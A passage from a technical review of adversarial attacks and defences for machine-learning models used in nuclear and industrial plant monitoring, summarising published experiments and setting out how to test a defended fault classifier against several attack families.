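Operators can provide another check if they have information that the attacker hasn't altered. Walter and colleagues show their confidence score to a remote operator instead of deleting suspicious objects automatically, though they didn't study how much information an operator can handle. In a plant, an operator who sees only the falsified readings may make the same mistake as the classifier. A gauge on the equipment or a visit to the pump would provide separate evidence.

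## What has been tested on nuclear systems

Nuclear plants already use machine learning for monitoring, and researchers have proposed it for diagnosis and control, but few have tested how the models behave under attack. The main published experiments use simulators or altered copies of recorded data. None of them tests several attacks against several defences, as the chemical-plant benchmark did.

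### Models that advise and models that control

The South Korean utility Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power uses AI to monitor five nuclear sites from one centre (*Detecting Nuclear Power Plant Anomalies with AI*, The Asia Business Daily, 2024). In *Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Models for Supporting Nuclear Plant Operations*, Park and Koo (2024) count operator support, which includes spotting abnormal conditions, predicting accidents and suggesting what to do, among the uses most likely to reach working plants. They add that plants may run only functions the regulator has licensed, which slows adoption because the usual methods for judging software reliability don't suit AI well. Researchers also propose machine learning for inspection and for robots, but none of the attack experiments involves either.

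These uses are mostly advisory, so an attacker has to mislead an operator as well as the model. That protection disappears if the model can act on the plant. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction between two kinds of virtual plant. A digital shadow receives data from the plant but sends nothing back. The paper describes this arrangement as typical of nuclear facilities isolated from outside networks. A full digital twin exchanges data in both directions.

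Their own twin is of the second type. It runs alongside PUR-1, a research reactor at Purdue University and the first US reactor licensed to operate with fully digital instrumentation and control. The twin combines physics simulations with machine learning, estimates the reactor's state in real time and can send recommended actions back. They ran it over a complete operating cycle and measured its accuracy and delay. They list cybersecurity among the future uses of this work. According to Theos and colleagues, most other nuclear twins are conceptual, fragmented or confined to non-nuclear test facilities, and only a few have been validated in operating reactors.

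*Resilient Machine Learning* (Khadka, Sthapit and colleagues, 2024) surveys research on attacks and defences in the nuclear industry, and the uses of machine learning that an adversary could threaten. They argue that tests should cover the data as well as the model. This is relevant to the nuclear experiments because the attacker in them mostly corrupts training records or sensor readings, not the software.

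### A diagnosis system with its attacks still to come

The nuclear study that most resembles the chemical-plant benchmark is *Assessing Cybersecurity Risks in AI-Based Nuclear Power Plant Operator Support System* (Chae, Kim and Koo, 2024). It sets out a plan to test a diagnosis model under development at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, but reports no attack results. The plan includes two evasion attacks, which search for the smallest input change that alters the diagnosis, and one poisoning attack, which plants a backdoor. The planned defences are adversarial training, mix-up and label smoothing.

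The paper is not evidence for or against any of the three defences, because its main text describes the experiments as plans and contains no success rates. According to its conclusion, however, the paper "highlighted the feasibility of inducing misdiagnosis" and explored how well the defences work.

Mix-up blends pairs of training examples and their labels:

x′ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ, y′ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

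With λ = 0.7, for example, a training window could be 70% coolant leak and 30% tube rupture, with a label in the same proportions. Label smoothing leaves the window alone and softens its label:

yₛ = (1 − α)y + α/K

Here K is the number of classes. With three accident types and α = 0.1, the correct type gets a label of 0.93 instead of 1, and the other two get 0.03 each. Both methods discourage extreme confidence, which could help with the danger Chae and colleagues stress most, a wrong diagnosis that looks certain and confuses the operators. But neither method trains the network on attacked inputs or checks whether labels are correct, so there is little reason to expect them to remove a backdoor.

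The plan leaves out white-box attacks because Chae and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that an attacker would know a nuclear plant's model in detail. This fits poorly with their poisoning scenario, in which the attacker gets corrupted data through the supplier's checks. Someone with that much access to the training process might well obtain the model too.

The backdoor attack also needs a clearer definition. The paper calls it a "hidden trigger" attack, a name that usually refers to poisoned examples with correct labels and no visible trigger. But the printed formula adds the trigger and changes the label to one the attacker chooses. That version is much easier to catch by checking labels, so a defence could work against only one of the two attacks.

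An autoencoder will check whether signals resemble its training data before they reach the diagnosis model. It will pass familiar signals on unchanged and try to repair unfamiliar ones. Testing the diagnosis model alone could therefore exaggerate the effect of large changes to the signals, which the autoencoder might catch, but small changes could still pass through untouched.

The developers are also considering knowledge distillation to help a model trained on simulators work with data from a real plant. Distillation at a high temperature can hide gradients, as it did in the chemical-plant benchmark, so a later test with FGSM could make this model look robust by accident.

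The paper's one experimental result is a map of which readings influenced the network's diagnosis of three simulated accidents. The influence was spread fairly evenly over many readings for a loss of coolant, shifted over time for a steam generator tube rupture, and had one prominent peak for an excess steam demand. Chae and colleagues treat such peaks as likely targets for an attacker.

That is a reasonable way to decide which sensors to protect first, but a reading that strongly influences the current answer may still have to change a lot before the answer reverses. The institute's earlier work, *Assessing Vulnerability of Nuclear AI using Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Chae and Koo, 2023), proposed pairing such maps with networks that estimate their own uncertainty. Explanations could also help an attacker. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Function Extraction Attacks*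 (Kim, Kim and Euom, 2025) examines how they could be used to copy a model.

### Poisoned training data in a reactor simulator

*Autonomous System Inference, Trojan, and Adversarial Reprogramming Attack and Defense* (Spirito and Lamb, 2023), an Idaho National Laboratory report, gives results for models meant to control a reactor. The report draws on a thesis from the same project, so the two count as one experiment. The test bed connects a simulator of a pressurised water reactor to a real industrial controller.

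Three models share the work:

1. A malfunction detector reads 70 plant variables and checks how well an autoencoder can rebuild them.
2. A classifier decides whether a steam generator is in steady operation or changing state.
3. A forecaster predicts the steam generator's flows and water levels a fraction of a second ahead.

The project built each model twice, once with manual tuning and once with software that chooses the design automatically. The training data came from a simulated reactor that alternated between 100% and 70% power. The project assumes the attacker is an insider who has access during an outage and fully understands the control system, a much stronger assumption than the Korean plan makes.

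In the poisoning attack, the insider set one feedwater flow in the training data to its highest recorded value, and the models were then retrained on the altered data. The malfunction detector and the classifier performed almost as well as before, but the forecaster failed badly. The table gives the forecaster's mean absolute error, with the manually tuned model's error on the poisoned training data calculated from a difference given in the report.

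| Data used to measure the error | Manual tuning, before | Manual tuning, after | Automatic tuning, before | Automatic tuning, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.060 | 0.141 | 0.012 | 0.097 |
| Live simulator, steady | 0.202 | – | 0.017 | 3.25 |
| Live simulator, changing power | 0.199 | 5.02 | 0.014 | 7.18 |

The error on the training data more than doubled for one version of the forecaster and rose about eightfold for the other. It stayed far below the error on live data, probably because the forecaster had learned the false values. An engineer who checked the retrained model only against the training data would have badly underestimated the damage. A test on a trusted clean recording would have shown its extent, since the error on live data with changing power rose 25-fold for one version and about 500-fold for the other.

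Spirito and Lamb call this attack a trojan, another word for a backdoor, but it has no trigger. The forecasts are always wrong, so the attack is far easier to find than the backdoors in Weng and colleagues' experiments, where accuracy on ordinary inputs looked normal.

The two versions failed in opposite directions. The manually tuned forecaster predicted too little flow, so the control system might pump in too much water. The automatically tuned one predicted up to 210 kilograms a second too much, so the steam generator might run dry. The malfunction detector gave no warning because it checks the plant, which was healthy, and not the forecaster. Adding more detectors of that kind would not have helped, but comparing each forecast with the flow measured a moment later probably would have.

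Spirito and Lamb think the most likely result is a shutdown and an investigation. They expect relief valves and injection systems to compensate, and they say a dangerous outcome would require further attacks on the safety systems. They also found that a false reading of one valve's position could trip the reactor during steady operation.

The project ran 18 attacks, covering training data, live data and the models themselves. Spirito and Lamb conclude that the two ways of building models are similarly resilient and that this proves neither is inherently more secure. A qualitative comparison on one simulator is too limited to prove that, and they also describe the automatically tuned forecaster as notably more susceptible to the poisoned data.

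The advice on backdoors deserves less weight than the forecasting results because it rests on general discussion. The recommendations to check training data, isolate the training environment and monitor the model are sensible. One example refers to "the dataset you shared earlier", which looks like leftover text from a chatbot.

### False readings in a heat-exchanger model

Physics simulations of coolant flow can take hours, so engineers train fast models, called surrogates, to imitate them. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) attacked four surrogates of a simulated heat exchanger. Each surrogate takes 102 inputs: the speed and temperature of the incoming fluid and the heat entering at 100 points along the wall. It predicts pressure and three components of velocity at 3,977 points. The researchers used 1,236 simulations for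 training and 310 for testing, and the surrogates' average errors ranged from 1.3% to 1.5%.

Their attack needs no gradients. It generates many candidate changes, keeps the ones that alter the prediction most, and combines them into new candidates. It can replace one, three, five or ten of the 102 inputs, and each new value must lie within one standard deviation of that input's average. An attack counts as successful if it moves the prediction by more than 30%.

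To explain why the surrogates differ, Roy and colleagues measure how strongly the whole predicted field responds to each input i, a sensitivity written sᵢ. They then calculate how many inputs share that sensitivity:

d_eff = (Σ sᵢ)² / Σ sᵢ²

The value of d_eff is 1 if a single input has all the influence and 102 if all inputs have equal influence. The strongest input must have a sensitivity of at least Σ sᵢ / d_eff, which roughly predicts how much damage one false reading can do. The fourth column of the table is calculated from this formula.

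| Surrogate | d_eff | Average sensitivity | Strongest input, at least | Success with 1 input | Success with 3 inputs | Success with 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POD-DeepONet | 1.02 | 0.0003 | 0.030 | 24.5% | 25.2% | 29.6% |
| S-DeepONet | 4.35 | 0.0008 | 0.019 | 17.1% | 94.5% | 100% |
| MIMONet | 31.9 | 0.0023 | 0.0073 | 9.4% | 13.1% | 36.1% |
| NOMAD | 31.3 | 0.0022 | 0.0072 | 8.6% | 22.6% | 62.3% |

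Ranking the surrogates by the fourth column gives the right order of vulnerability for attacks on one input, but not for attacks on three or ten. POD-DeepONet is the easiest to disturb with a single false reading, but falsifying more readings hardly helps the attacker. It builds every prediction from 32 fixed patterns, which limits how far the output can move. S-DeepONet has no such limit, and it processes the wall heat as a sequence, so the last few values strongly affect everything it predicts.

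The choice of attack matters for surrogates too. On S-DeepONet, when the attacker could change at least three inputs, the evolutionary search succeeded 94% to 100% of the time, compared with 6% to 44% for PGD. On NOMAD with ten inputs, PGD did better, at 82% against 66%. Testing with only one of these attacks would have overstated the robustness of at least one surrogate.

It is less clear how much of the damage comes from a weakness in the surrogates. The success measure compares the surrogate's prediction for the false inputs with its prediction for the true ones. But an accurate physics code given the same false inlet speed would also give a wrong answer, because the real flow depends on that speed. Pressure drop grows with about the square of speed, so going from 4.25 to 4.77 metres a second, the two ends of the attacker's range, would raise the speed by 12% and the pressure drop by roughly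 26%.

For three of the four surrogates, every successful attack on a single input changed the inlet speed or temperature. Part of the measured error must therefore be the correct response to a false reading. Roy and colleagues prove a related result, that an accurate surrogate inherits the sensitivities of the system it imitates. Running the original simulation on the false inputs would separate the correct response from the surrogate's own mistakes.

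They also tested random changes, which rarely succeeded. With three inputs changed, random changes to S-DeepONet succeeded 1.0% of the time and the attack 94.5%, which is good evidence that the search found something specific. The comparison means less when only one input is changed, because a random choice among 102 inputs picks the inlet speed or temperature only about 2% of the time.

Some of the attacks were also easier to detect than the abstract suggests. It describes the errors, which reached 37% to 63% in the worst cases, as "completely undetectable by standard validation metrics". All the successful attacks on one input passed a check for unusual outputs, but only 0% to 28% of those on three or more inputs did. So for S-DeepONet with three inputs, at most about 26% of the test cases had both a successful attack and an output that looked normal.

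The false inputs may be easier to spot than Roy and colleagues suggest. They argue that an unusual combination of readings would pass a statistical check, but their calculation treats the readings as independent. In the simulations, all 100 heat values lie on one smooth curve that falls to zero at both ends. Many attacks on S-DeepONet change the last three values, where the curve should be below about 2,000 watts per square metre. If the paper's single range for wall heat applies at every position, the lowest value an attacker can insert there is 6,285. A check that the readings form a smooth curve would catch such a value.

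Such a check wouldn't catch a false inlet speed, which looks ordinary on its own. The false value has to be near the average, but the true value may be far from it, so the change can reach almost three standard deviations. That is about ten times the largest budget in the chemical-plant benchmark. Roy and colleagues recommend protecting the inlet sensors first, and an obvious way would be to add a second, independent flow meter.

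They tested no defences but suggest several, including physical consistency checks, training that spreads sensitivity over more inputs, formal proofs for limited operating ranges, and combining different surrogates. They support the last idea by noting that attacks designed for one surrogate worked on another only 2% to 36% of the time. But those attacks targeted one surrogate at a time, and an attacker could target them all together, as He and colleagues did with image classifiers.

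The example also differs considerably from a reactor. Its inlet temperature ranges from −10 to 50 °C, far below the coolant temperature in a power reactor. The paper warns of displaced hotspots and misreported temperatures, but its surrogates predict only pressure and velocity.

### Finding manipulated data from a sodium loop

Argonne National Laboratory in the United States has a test loop that circulates molten sodium, as some advanced reactors would, but contains no nuclear fuel. In *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure*, Blakely, Li and colleagues (2025) used 30 days of recordings from 214 of the loop's sensors and settings. They altered copies of the recordings to imitate 15 kinds of cyberattack at five levels of severity, then ran 300 experiments to test whether four detectors could tell the altered data from the original.

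This test measures how well detectors find false plant data. The attacks were not designed to fool any particular detector, so the scores don't measure how well the detectors would do against someone trying to evade them. Erba and Tippenhauer's attacks on four other industrial detectors suggest that the difference could be large.

| Detector | How it works | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Change point detection | Looks for sudden shifts in each signal's statistics | 0.785 |
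| LSTM, a network with memory | Measures how poorly it can reproduce a 25-minute sequence | 0.636 |
| Dependency violation | Checks whether 100 pairs of sensors still move together | 0.621 |
| Autoencoder | Measures how poorly it can rebuild the readings | 0.580 |

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Change point detection clearly performed best of the four methods, while the margins of error of the other three overlap. It is also the only one that follows fairly simple statistical rules throughout, so the more complex models did no better on average.

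Blakely and colleagues give average scores for seven of the attack scenarios.

| Scenario | Mean AUC | How the detectors compared |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that break physical relationships | 0.903 | Checks on pairs of sensors did well |
| Temperature spike and recovery | 0.812 | All four did well |
| Coordinated attack on several sites | 0.739 | – |
| Valves changed in sequence | 0.678 | Change point detection did well, the autoencoder poorly |
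| Old data replayed | 0.643 | The LSTM did best |
| Data transplanted from another facility | 0.611 | Checks on pairs of sensors did poorly |
| Slow loss of precision with added noise | 0.592 | Hard for all |

The differences between scenarios make sense because replayed or transplanted data come from real operation, so the sensor readings are still consistent with each other. A detector that checks for broken relationships between sensors is likely to find little, whereas one that tracks changes over time may detect that the data don't fit that point in time. This supports combining detectors, as Blakely and colleagues recommend, though they did not test a combination.

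The paper contradicts itself on some of these figures. According to the abstract, the coordinated attack is the easiest to detect, with an AUC of 0.739, but two scenarios in the table score higher. Those two scores may come from the best detector for each scenario rather than an average over all four detectors. Depending on how they are interpreted, the scenarios without published scores average between 0.61 and 0.66, which is not much better than guessing. The paper also lists 16 scenarios but gives the total as 12 in two passages.

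A bigger doubt comes from Blakely and colleagues' finding that severity had little connection to detection, even though the strongest version of each attack was 100 times as large as the weakest. For two scenarios, they report that stronger attacks were harder to detect, with correlations of −0.28 and −0.245. With 20 experiments per scenario, correlations this small could easily arise by chance.

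Some of the weakest attacks may barely have changed the data. Delays ranged from 0.3 to 30 seconds, but the processed data had only one reading every 30 seconds, so four of the five delays were shorter than the gap between readings. The average AUC therefore mixes harmful attacks with some that would be invisible and harmless. An average for the strongest level alone would be more useful to plant operators.

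False alarms would also be a problem. The LSTM and the autoencoder raise an alarm when their error exceeds the 85th percentile of the errors in training, so about 15% of ordinary records would trigger each of them. With a reading every 30 seconds, that is about 430 false alarms a day from each. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more attacks. Blakely and colleagues suggest that an AUC of 0.90 to 0.95, which doesn't depend on the threshold, could justify automatic defensive action. That seems premature because real attacks are so rare.

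Researchers also lack examples of real attacks to learn from. *Deep Autoencoding Gaussian Mixture Model for Detection of Manipulation Attacks* (Bae, Shin and Lee, 2024) addresses this with a detector for nuclear plant data that suits cases where anomalous training examples are scarce. The Argonne study took a similar approach and trained its detectors on data from normal operation.

### Between the simulator and a working plant

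The Idaho experiment and the heat-exchanger study included attacks but tested no defences. The Argonne experiment tested four detectors on many kinds of false data, but included no attack aimed at a detector. If the Korean group completes its plan, it will have tested each of three defences against each of three attacks. Until then, engineers have to extrapolate from the chemical-plant classifiers, which adversarial training protected, to judge whether it would also protect a nuclear diagnosis model.

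Some of that extrapolation is reasonable. FGSM will give misleading results on a network with a masked gradient whether the inputs come from a chemical plant or a reactor, because the cause is arithmetic. Extrapolating the size of the effects is harder to justify. The surrogates and the forecaster predict quantities instead of choosing between classes, so a defence has to be judged by whether the remaining error is large enough, and in the wrong direction, to change a decision. An error of 5% could matter near a safety limit and one of 30% might be harmless far from it, but the heat-exchanger study uses the same 30% threshold everywhere.

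Real data would not fill every gap either, because serious reactor accidents are so rare that a diagnosis model has to learn them almost entirely from simulators. Its accuracy on a real accident is uncertain even without an attacker. A defence could reduce that accuracy further if it lowers accuracy on clean data, as adversarial training did in the chemical-plant benchmark. None of the nuclear studies measures this loss for reactor accidents.

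None of these studies follows an attack through to its effect on a plant with operators and an independent protection system. Spirito and Lamb come closest, but they reason about how the safety systems would respond and don't report a test of them. Chae and colleagues worry that a confident wrong diagnosis could mislead operators, but they have no results from people using the system. The published work shows that false data can badly distort some nuclear models, but it doesn't show how often such an attack would harm a working plant or that any particular defence would stop it.

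The Purdue reactor could help narrow that gap, since it has digital controls and a twin that runs in sync with it. Researchers could test attacks by altering copies of its recordings, as the Argonne group did with its sodium loop, without sending false data to the reactor itself. The recordings would include real noise and power changes but not a real accident, and a research reactor is much smaller and simpler than a power station.

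## Testing a defended model against several attack families

No nuclear study so far provides a multi-attack test that an assessor could copy, so the assessor has to design one. The work has five steps:

1. State what the attacker can reach and wants to achieve.
2. Convert the perturbation budget into plant units.
3. Choose attacks from every family within the attacker's reach.
4. Add an attack designed for the defence in use.
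5. Report clean, lowest and union accuracy, and count the errors that matter for safety separately.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give detailed advice on testing a defended model against several attack families. They warn that a useless defence could pass every item on their checklist, and that some of the strongest defences do not pass them all.

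### What the attacker can reach

A robustness claim is testable only if it specifies the attacker. A test can disprove "someone who controls two sensors cannot hide a coolant leak", but not "this classifier is robust". Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In a plant, those capabilities depend mostly on what the attacker can access.

| Access | Attacks to test |
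|---|---|
| One sensor or its cable | Large changes to one signal, with the same false value in every window that contains the reading |
| A gateway or controller | Changes to many signals, delays and replayed data |
| The classifier's answers | Transfer attacks, model theft and membership inference |
| A copy of the model | White-box attacks |
| Training data or the supplier's systems | Poisoning and backdoors |

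The assessor should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot work it out from the model's answers. The random padding in the power-grid detector meets both conditions, since it changes with every use. A secret rounding grid probably fails the second, because an attacker who can query the model could find the points where its answers change abruptly.

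They also say that an attack outside a defence's stated limits does not break the defence. If a supplier claims robustness to L-infinity changes of up to 0.3, an attack that succeeds by changing one sensor reading by 3 doesn't disprove the claim, but it may show that the claim is of little use to the plant.

### From standard deviations to plant units

The budgets in the chemical-plant benchmark are in standard deviations, which mean little to an operator. Multiplying a budget by a sensor's standard deviation converts it to plant units. The sensors in this table are invented.

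| Sensor | Standard deviation | Change at a budget of 0.3 | Largest change that passes the plausibility check | That change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | 20 kPa | 6 kPa | 30 kPa | 1.5 |
| Temperature | 0.5 °C | 0.15 °C | 2 °C | 4 |
| Flow | 4 m³/h | 1.2 m³/h | 1 m³/h | 0.25 |

A budget of 0.3 is far too small for pressure and temperature and slightly too large for flow. The assessor can instead set a separate limit for each sensor, and PGD can move any reading outside its limit back inside after every step.

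The standard deviation also depends on the recordings used to calculate it. The benchmark's recordings include many faults, so readings vary more than they do in normal operation. A change of 0.3 standard deviations could therefore be conspicuous when there is no fault.

### Attacks that fail in different ways

Testing with more attacks helps only if they search for adversarial examples in different ways. Carlini and colleagues note that PGD and the basic iterative method are nearly identical apart from PGD's random starting point, so running both adds little. They also warn against testing only with the attack used in training. For gradient attacks, they suggest starting with PGD for L-infinity changes and Carlini–Wagner for L2. They suggest adding attacks that use no gradients, including some that rely only on the predicted label, and a transfer attack from a model as similar to the defended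 one as possible.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, which automates part of this testing. It runs four attacks and counts an input as broken if any of them succeeds, so its main figure is a union accuracy.

Two of the four are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. They start with steps of twice the budget. At set checkpoints, they halve the step if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, and then continue from the best point found. One version uses the ordinary loss. The other uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

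DLR = −(score of the correct class − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

Multiplying every score by 100 leaves the DLR loss unchanged, so inflating the scores, as defensive distillation does, is not enough alone to hide the gradient. Across 43 models trained for L-infinity robustness, the best fixed-step PGD attack with the ordinary loss left an average accuracy of 54.8%. Adjusting the step size lowered this only to 54.0%, but also switching to the DLR loss lowered it to 48.5%.

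The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random and uses no gradients.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. For all but one, accuracy under attack was lower than the paper had reported, and for 13 it was more than 10 percentage points lower. The table shows four of the CIFAR-10 results in per cent, with each model labelled by the first author of its paper.

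| Model | No attack | Reported under attack | PGD, ordinary loss | PGD, DLR loss | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.1 | 47.0 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| Wang | 92.8 | 66.9 | 69.6 | 29.7 | 29.1 | 66.8 | 26.9 |
| Xiao | 79.3 | 52.4 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |
| Pang | 93.5 | 31.4 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 |

No single attack would have been enough to test these models. On Pang's model, PGD left accuracy at 89.5% with the ordinary loss but reduced it to zero with the DLR loss. FAB caused no misclassifications on Xiao's model, where the gradient-free attack lowered accuracy the most.

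On each of the 49 models, union accuracy is at most about two percentage points below the lowest accuracy under any single attack. The gap may be larger for attacks from different families, because all four attacks tested here use the same norm and budget.

### Where the standard tools stop

AutoAttack needs adapting for fault classifiers. Its DLR loss requires at least three classes, and the targeted version requires four, so neither can test a detector that answers only "fault" or "normal". The targeted version also aims at only the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. The plant benchmark's classifiers have 28 wrong classes for each window, so "normal" may not be among those nine. An assessor worried about missed faults should always add "normal" as a target.

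The paper's image attacks also assume inputs between 0 and 1, but standardised sensor readings can be negative or much larger. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test and do not claim that it is the ultimate one.

*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes RobustBench, a leaderboard of more than 120 defended models. The leaderboard lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack beside its lowest known accuracy under any attack, which is useful because a tailored attack can lower accuracy further than AutoAttack does. The paper's own tool, AutoAE, automatically chooses a combination of attacks instead of using AutoAttack's fixed four, but it still draws on known attacks.

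*Robust Machine Learning Against Adversarial Attacks* (Silva, 2025) presents AURORA, a tool for tabular data. Silva found that most existing attacks are suited to images and produce invalid or unrealistic records in tables. Correcting these records lowered the attacks' success rate, so an assessor should discard impossible records before counting successes. AURORA also offers a worst-case score based only on the most effective attacks.

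AURORA gives less weight to attacks that move a record far from the original. That makes sense if a large change would look suspicious, but it could understate the danger from an intruder who changes one plant sensor's reading by a large amount within its plausible range.

| Tool | Main limit for a plant |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | One norm per run, and no knowledge of the particular defence |
| RobustBench | Image classifiers, ranked mainly by AutoAttack |
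| AutoAE | Combines existing attacks without designing new ones |
| AURORA | Discounts large changes |
| AIRI's fault-diagnosis library | Six standard attacks and no adaptive versions |

### An attack on the defence itself

To design an adaptive attack, an assessor first needs to know why the standard attacks fail. Carlini and colleagues recommend switching off parts of the defence to find out. If a defence uses randomness, the assessor can fix the random choice, confirm that the attack now works, and then restore the randomness gradually. If it uses rounding, the assessor can start with a grid too fine to have any effect and make it coarser in steps. An attack that still fails on the weakened model probably contains a mistake.

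The assessor also needs to test any newly written attack on a model already known to be weak. Even a serious attempt can miss the best attack, as Tramèr and colleagues showed by breaking thirteen defences.

According to the subtitle of *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), fixing one line of code breaks Sabre, a published defence. Sabre's designers had tested it with five attacks, including AutoAttack.

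The critique compares the tests run by Sabre's developers with the 2019 checklist and includes their replies. They said that gradient-free attacks and random noise were outside their threat model, which covered only gradient-based attacks, and that they had left attacks designed against Sabre for future work. A threat model can limit what an attacker has access to, but it is a poor way to rule out search methods, because an attacker with that access can use any of them. Carlini and colleagues make the same point about limits on computing time, since few realistic attackers could calculate 100 gradient steps but not 1,000.

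In another reply, the designers say that iterative attacks would have beaten single-step ones if they had changed only the inputs that the model classified correctly. This suggests that the attacks accidentally corrected some of the model's wrong answers and that the test counted these corrections as robustness. A sound test does not change inputs that the model already misclassifies.

### Checks that expose a weak test

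Some checks need no knowledge of the defence because they compare attacks with each other. Most of these checks look for the warning signs of gradient masking. The autoencoder in the plant benchmark fails several of them. The table shows its results on the GRU at a budget of 0.30.

| Check | Expected in a sound test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Many steps against one | PGD leaves no more accuracy than FGSM | Fails: 0.74 against 0.59 |
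| White-box against transfer | The best white-box attack does more damage | Fails: 0.59 against 0.52 |
| White-box against random noise | Every white-box attack does more damage | Fails: PGD leaves 0.74, DeepFool 0.76 and noise 0.73 |
| Larger budgets | Accuracy falls | Fails for DeepFool, which leaves 0.76 at all eleven budgets |
| Unlimited budget | Accuracy reaches zero | Not tested |
| Twice as many steps | Accuracy falls no further | Not reported |

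The first two checks also fail for the autoencoder on the MLP and the TCN. Its lowest accuracies, between 0.51 and 0.53, are therefore probably too high, possibly because some of the attacks were calculated for the classifier without the autoencoder in front of it. These results are too doubtful to support Pozdnyakov and colleagues' optimism about autoencoders.

The check with an unlimited budget works because an attacker with no limit can reduce any classifier's accuracy to zero. For example, the attacker could replace a fault window with a recording of normal operation, which the classifier should then call normal. If accuracy stays above zero, the attack is failing to find changes that must exist. The benchmark only tests budgets up to 0.30, so it cannot show the budget at which adversarial training fails.

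Carlini and colleagues also suggest starting each search from at least ten random points and trying a few hundred thousand random changes on about a hundred inputs.

### Counting missed faults

Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting results for each input, so that a model's strong result under a weak attack cannot offset a failure under a strong one. Each row would hold one window, its true state and the classifier's output under every attack. The assessor can then calculate union accuracy and a stricter safety figure, the share of fault windows that at least one attack causes the classifier to label "normal".

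Measuring the rate of missed faults requires targeted attacks. An untargeted attack stops at the nearest wrong answer, which will often be another fault, so it could underestimate how often an attacker can cause a missed fault.

A classifier that misses a fault in one window can still detect it in a later one. If an attack hides a fault in 80% of windows and its successes are independent, the classifier reports the fault after five windows on average, or about 15 minutes at one reading every three minutes. The successes will probably cluster, however, because neighbouring windows share most of their readings. The assessor should therefore report how long the attack delays the first correct alarm for each fault, along with the usual false-alarm rate.

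### Choosing between three options

The plant benchmark can show how a choice of defence depends on the figure used. On the TCN, clean accuracy is 0.90 with no defence, 0.89 with the combination of FGSM training and rounding, and 0.77 with PGD training. The lowest accuracies under attack are 0.19, 0.42 and 0.72. If a share q of the inputs is under attack, average accuracy is:

(1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × lowest accuracy

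| Share under attack | No defence | Combination | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.893 | 0.885 | 0.770 |
| 10% | 0.829 | 0.843 | 0.765 |
| 50% | 0.545 | 0.655 | 0.745 |

No defence is best below about 4%, the combination is best from there to about 29%, and adversarial training is best above that.

The first of these points is very uncertain because it depends on a difference of one percentage point in clean accuracy, which is about as large as the published spread for the unprotected TCN. If the difference were two percentage points, it would move to 8%, and if there were no difference, there would be no case for leaving the model undefended.

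The second point assumes that the attacker uses the same method on every window. Using union accuracy instead would put the point somewhere between 14% and 44%, because union accuracy could be from 0 to 0.42 for the combination and from 0.57 to 0.72 for adversarial training.

All these figures treat every error as equally harmful. Let w be the average harm of an error under attack divided by that of an ordinary error. Compared with the combination, adversarial training makes 12 more errors in every 100 ordinary windows and 30 fewer in every 100 attacked ones. It is therefore the better choice when:

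0.30 × w × q > 0.12 × (1 − q)

The same calculation gives the point at which the combination overtakes no defence.

| w | Combination overtakes no defence | Adversarial training overtakes the combination |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30% | 80% |
| 1 | 4.2% | 29% |
| 10 | 0.43% | 3.8% |
| 100 | 0.04% | 0.4% |

Missed faults change w only if they make up a different share of errors under attack than of ordinary errors. Suppose a missed fault does 100 units of harm and any other error does 1. If 10% of ordinary errors are missed faults, an ordinary error does 10.9 units of harm on average. If every error under attack is a missed fault, the average under attack is 100 units, so w is about 9. But if missed faults make up 10% of errors in both cases, w is 1 and the choice stays the same, however serious a missed fault is.

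The value of w can also fall below 1 if the attacker mostly causes false alarms while the ordinary errors that the defence adds are mostly missed faults. The benchmark doesn't report how many errors of each kind its models make, so nobody can calculate w from it.

### Why an attack rate is a poor basis for the choice

The calculation also needs a value for q, which an attacker can change at will. Engineers can use years of records to estimate how often a pump fails, because pump failures are not timed to do the most harm. Years without an attack are a much weaker guide to next year, when someone may have a new motive or a new way in.

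An average over time can also hide the only period that matters. One day of attacks in ten years is 0.03% of the windows. Even with w at 100, the average is slightly better with no defence, although the unprotected TCN would classify only 19% of windows correctly on that day. The attacker's method depends on the defence too, since an attacker who knows the plant uses the combination will pick PGD.

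A safer rule is to set a minimum detection rate for each fault in ordinary operation, discard the defences that fall below any minimum, and choose the one with the highest union accuracy from the rest. A minimum overall clean accuracy of 0.85 would rule out the benchmark's adversarial training, however well it resists attacks.

Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable if attacks are very unlikely and errors under attack would do little harm. The second condition will often not hold for a model whose mistakes can affect safety.

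### What a test without failures can show

Suppose a model has no failures in n independent random trials. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence limit of roughly 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 0.0001% |

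The trials have to be independent and drawn from the conditions in which the model will work. Successive 32-step windows share 31 steps, so 3,000 windows include only 94 that don't overlap. Treating those 94 as independent gives a limit of about 3%, which is still optimistic if they all come from the same week of operation.

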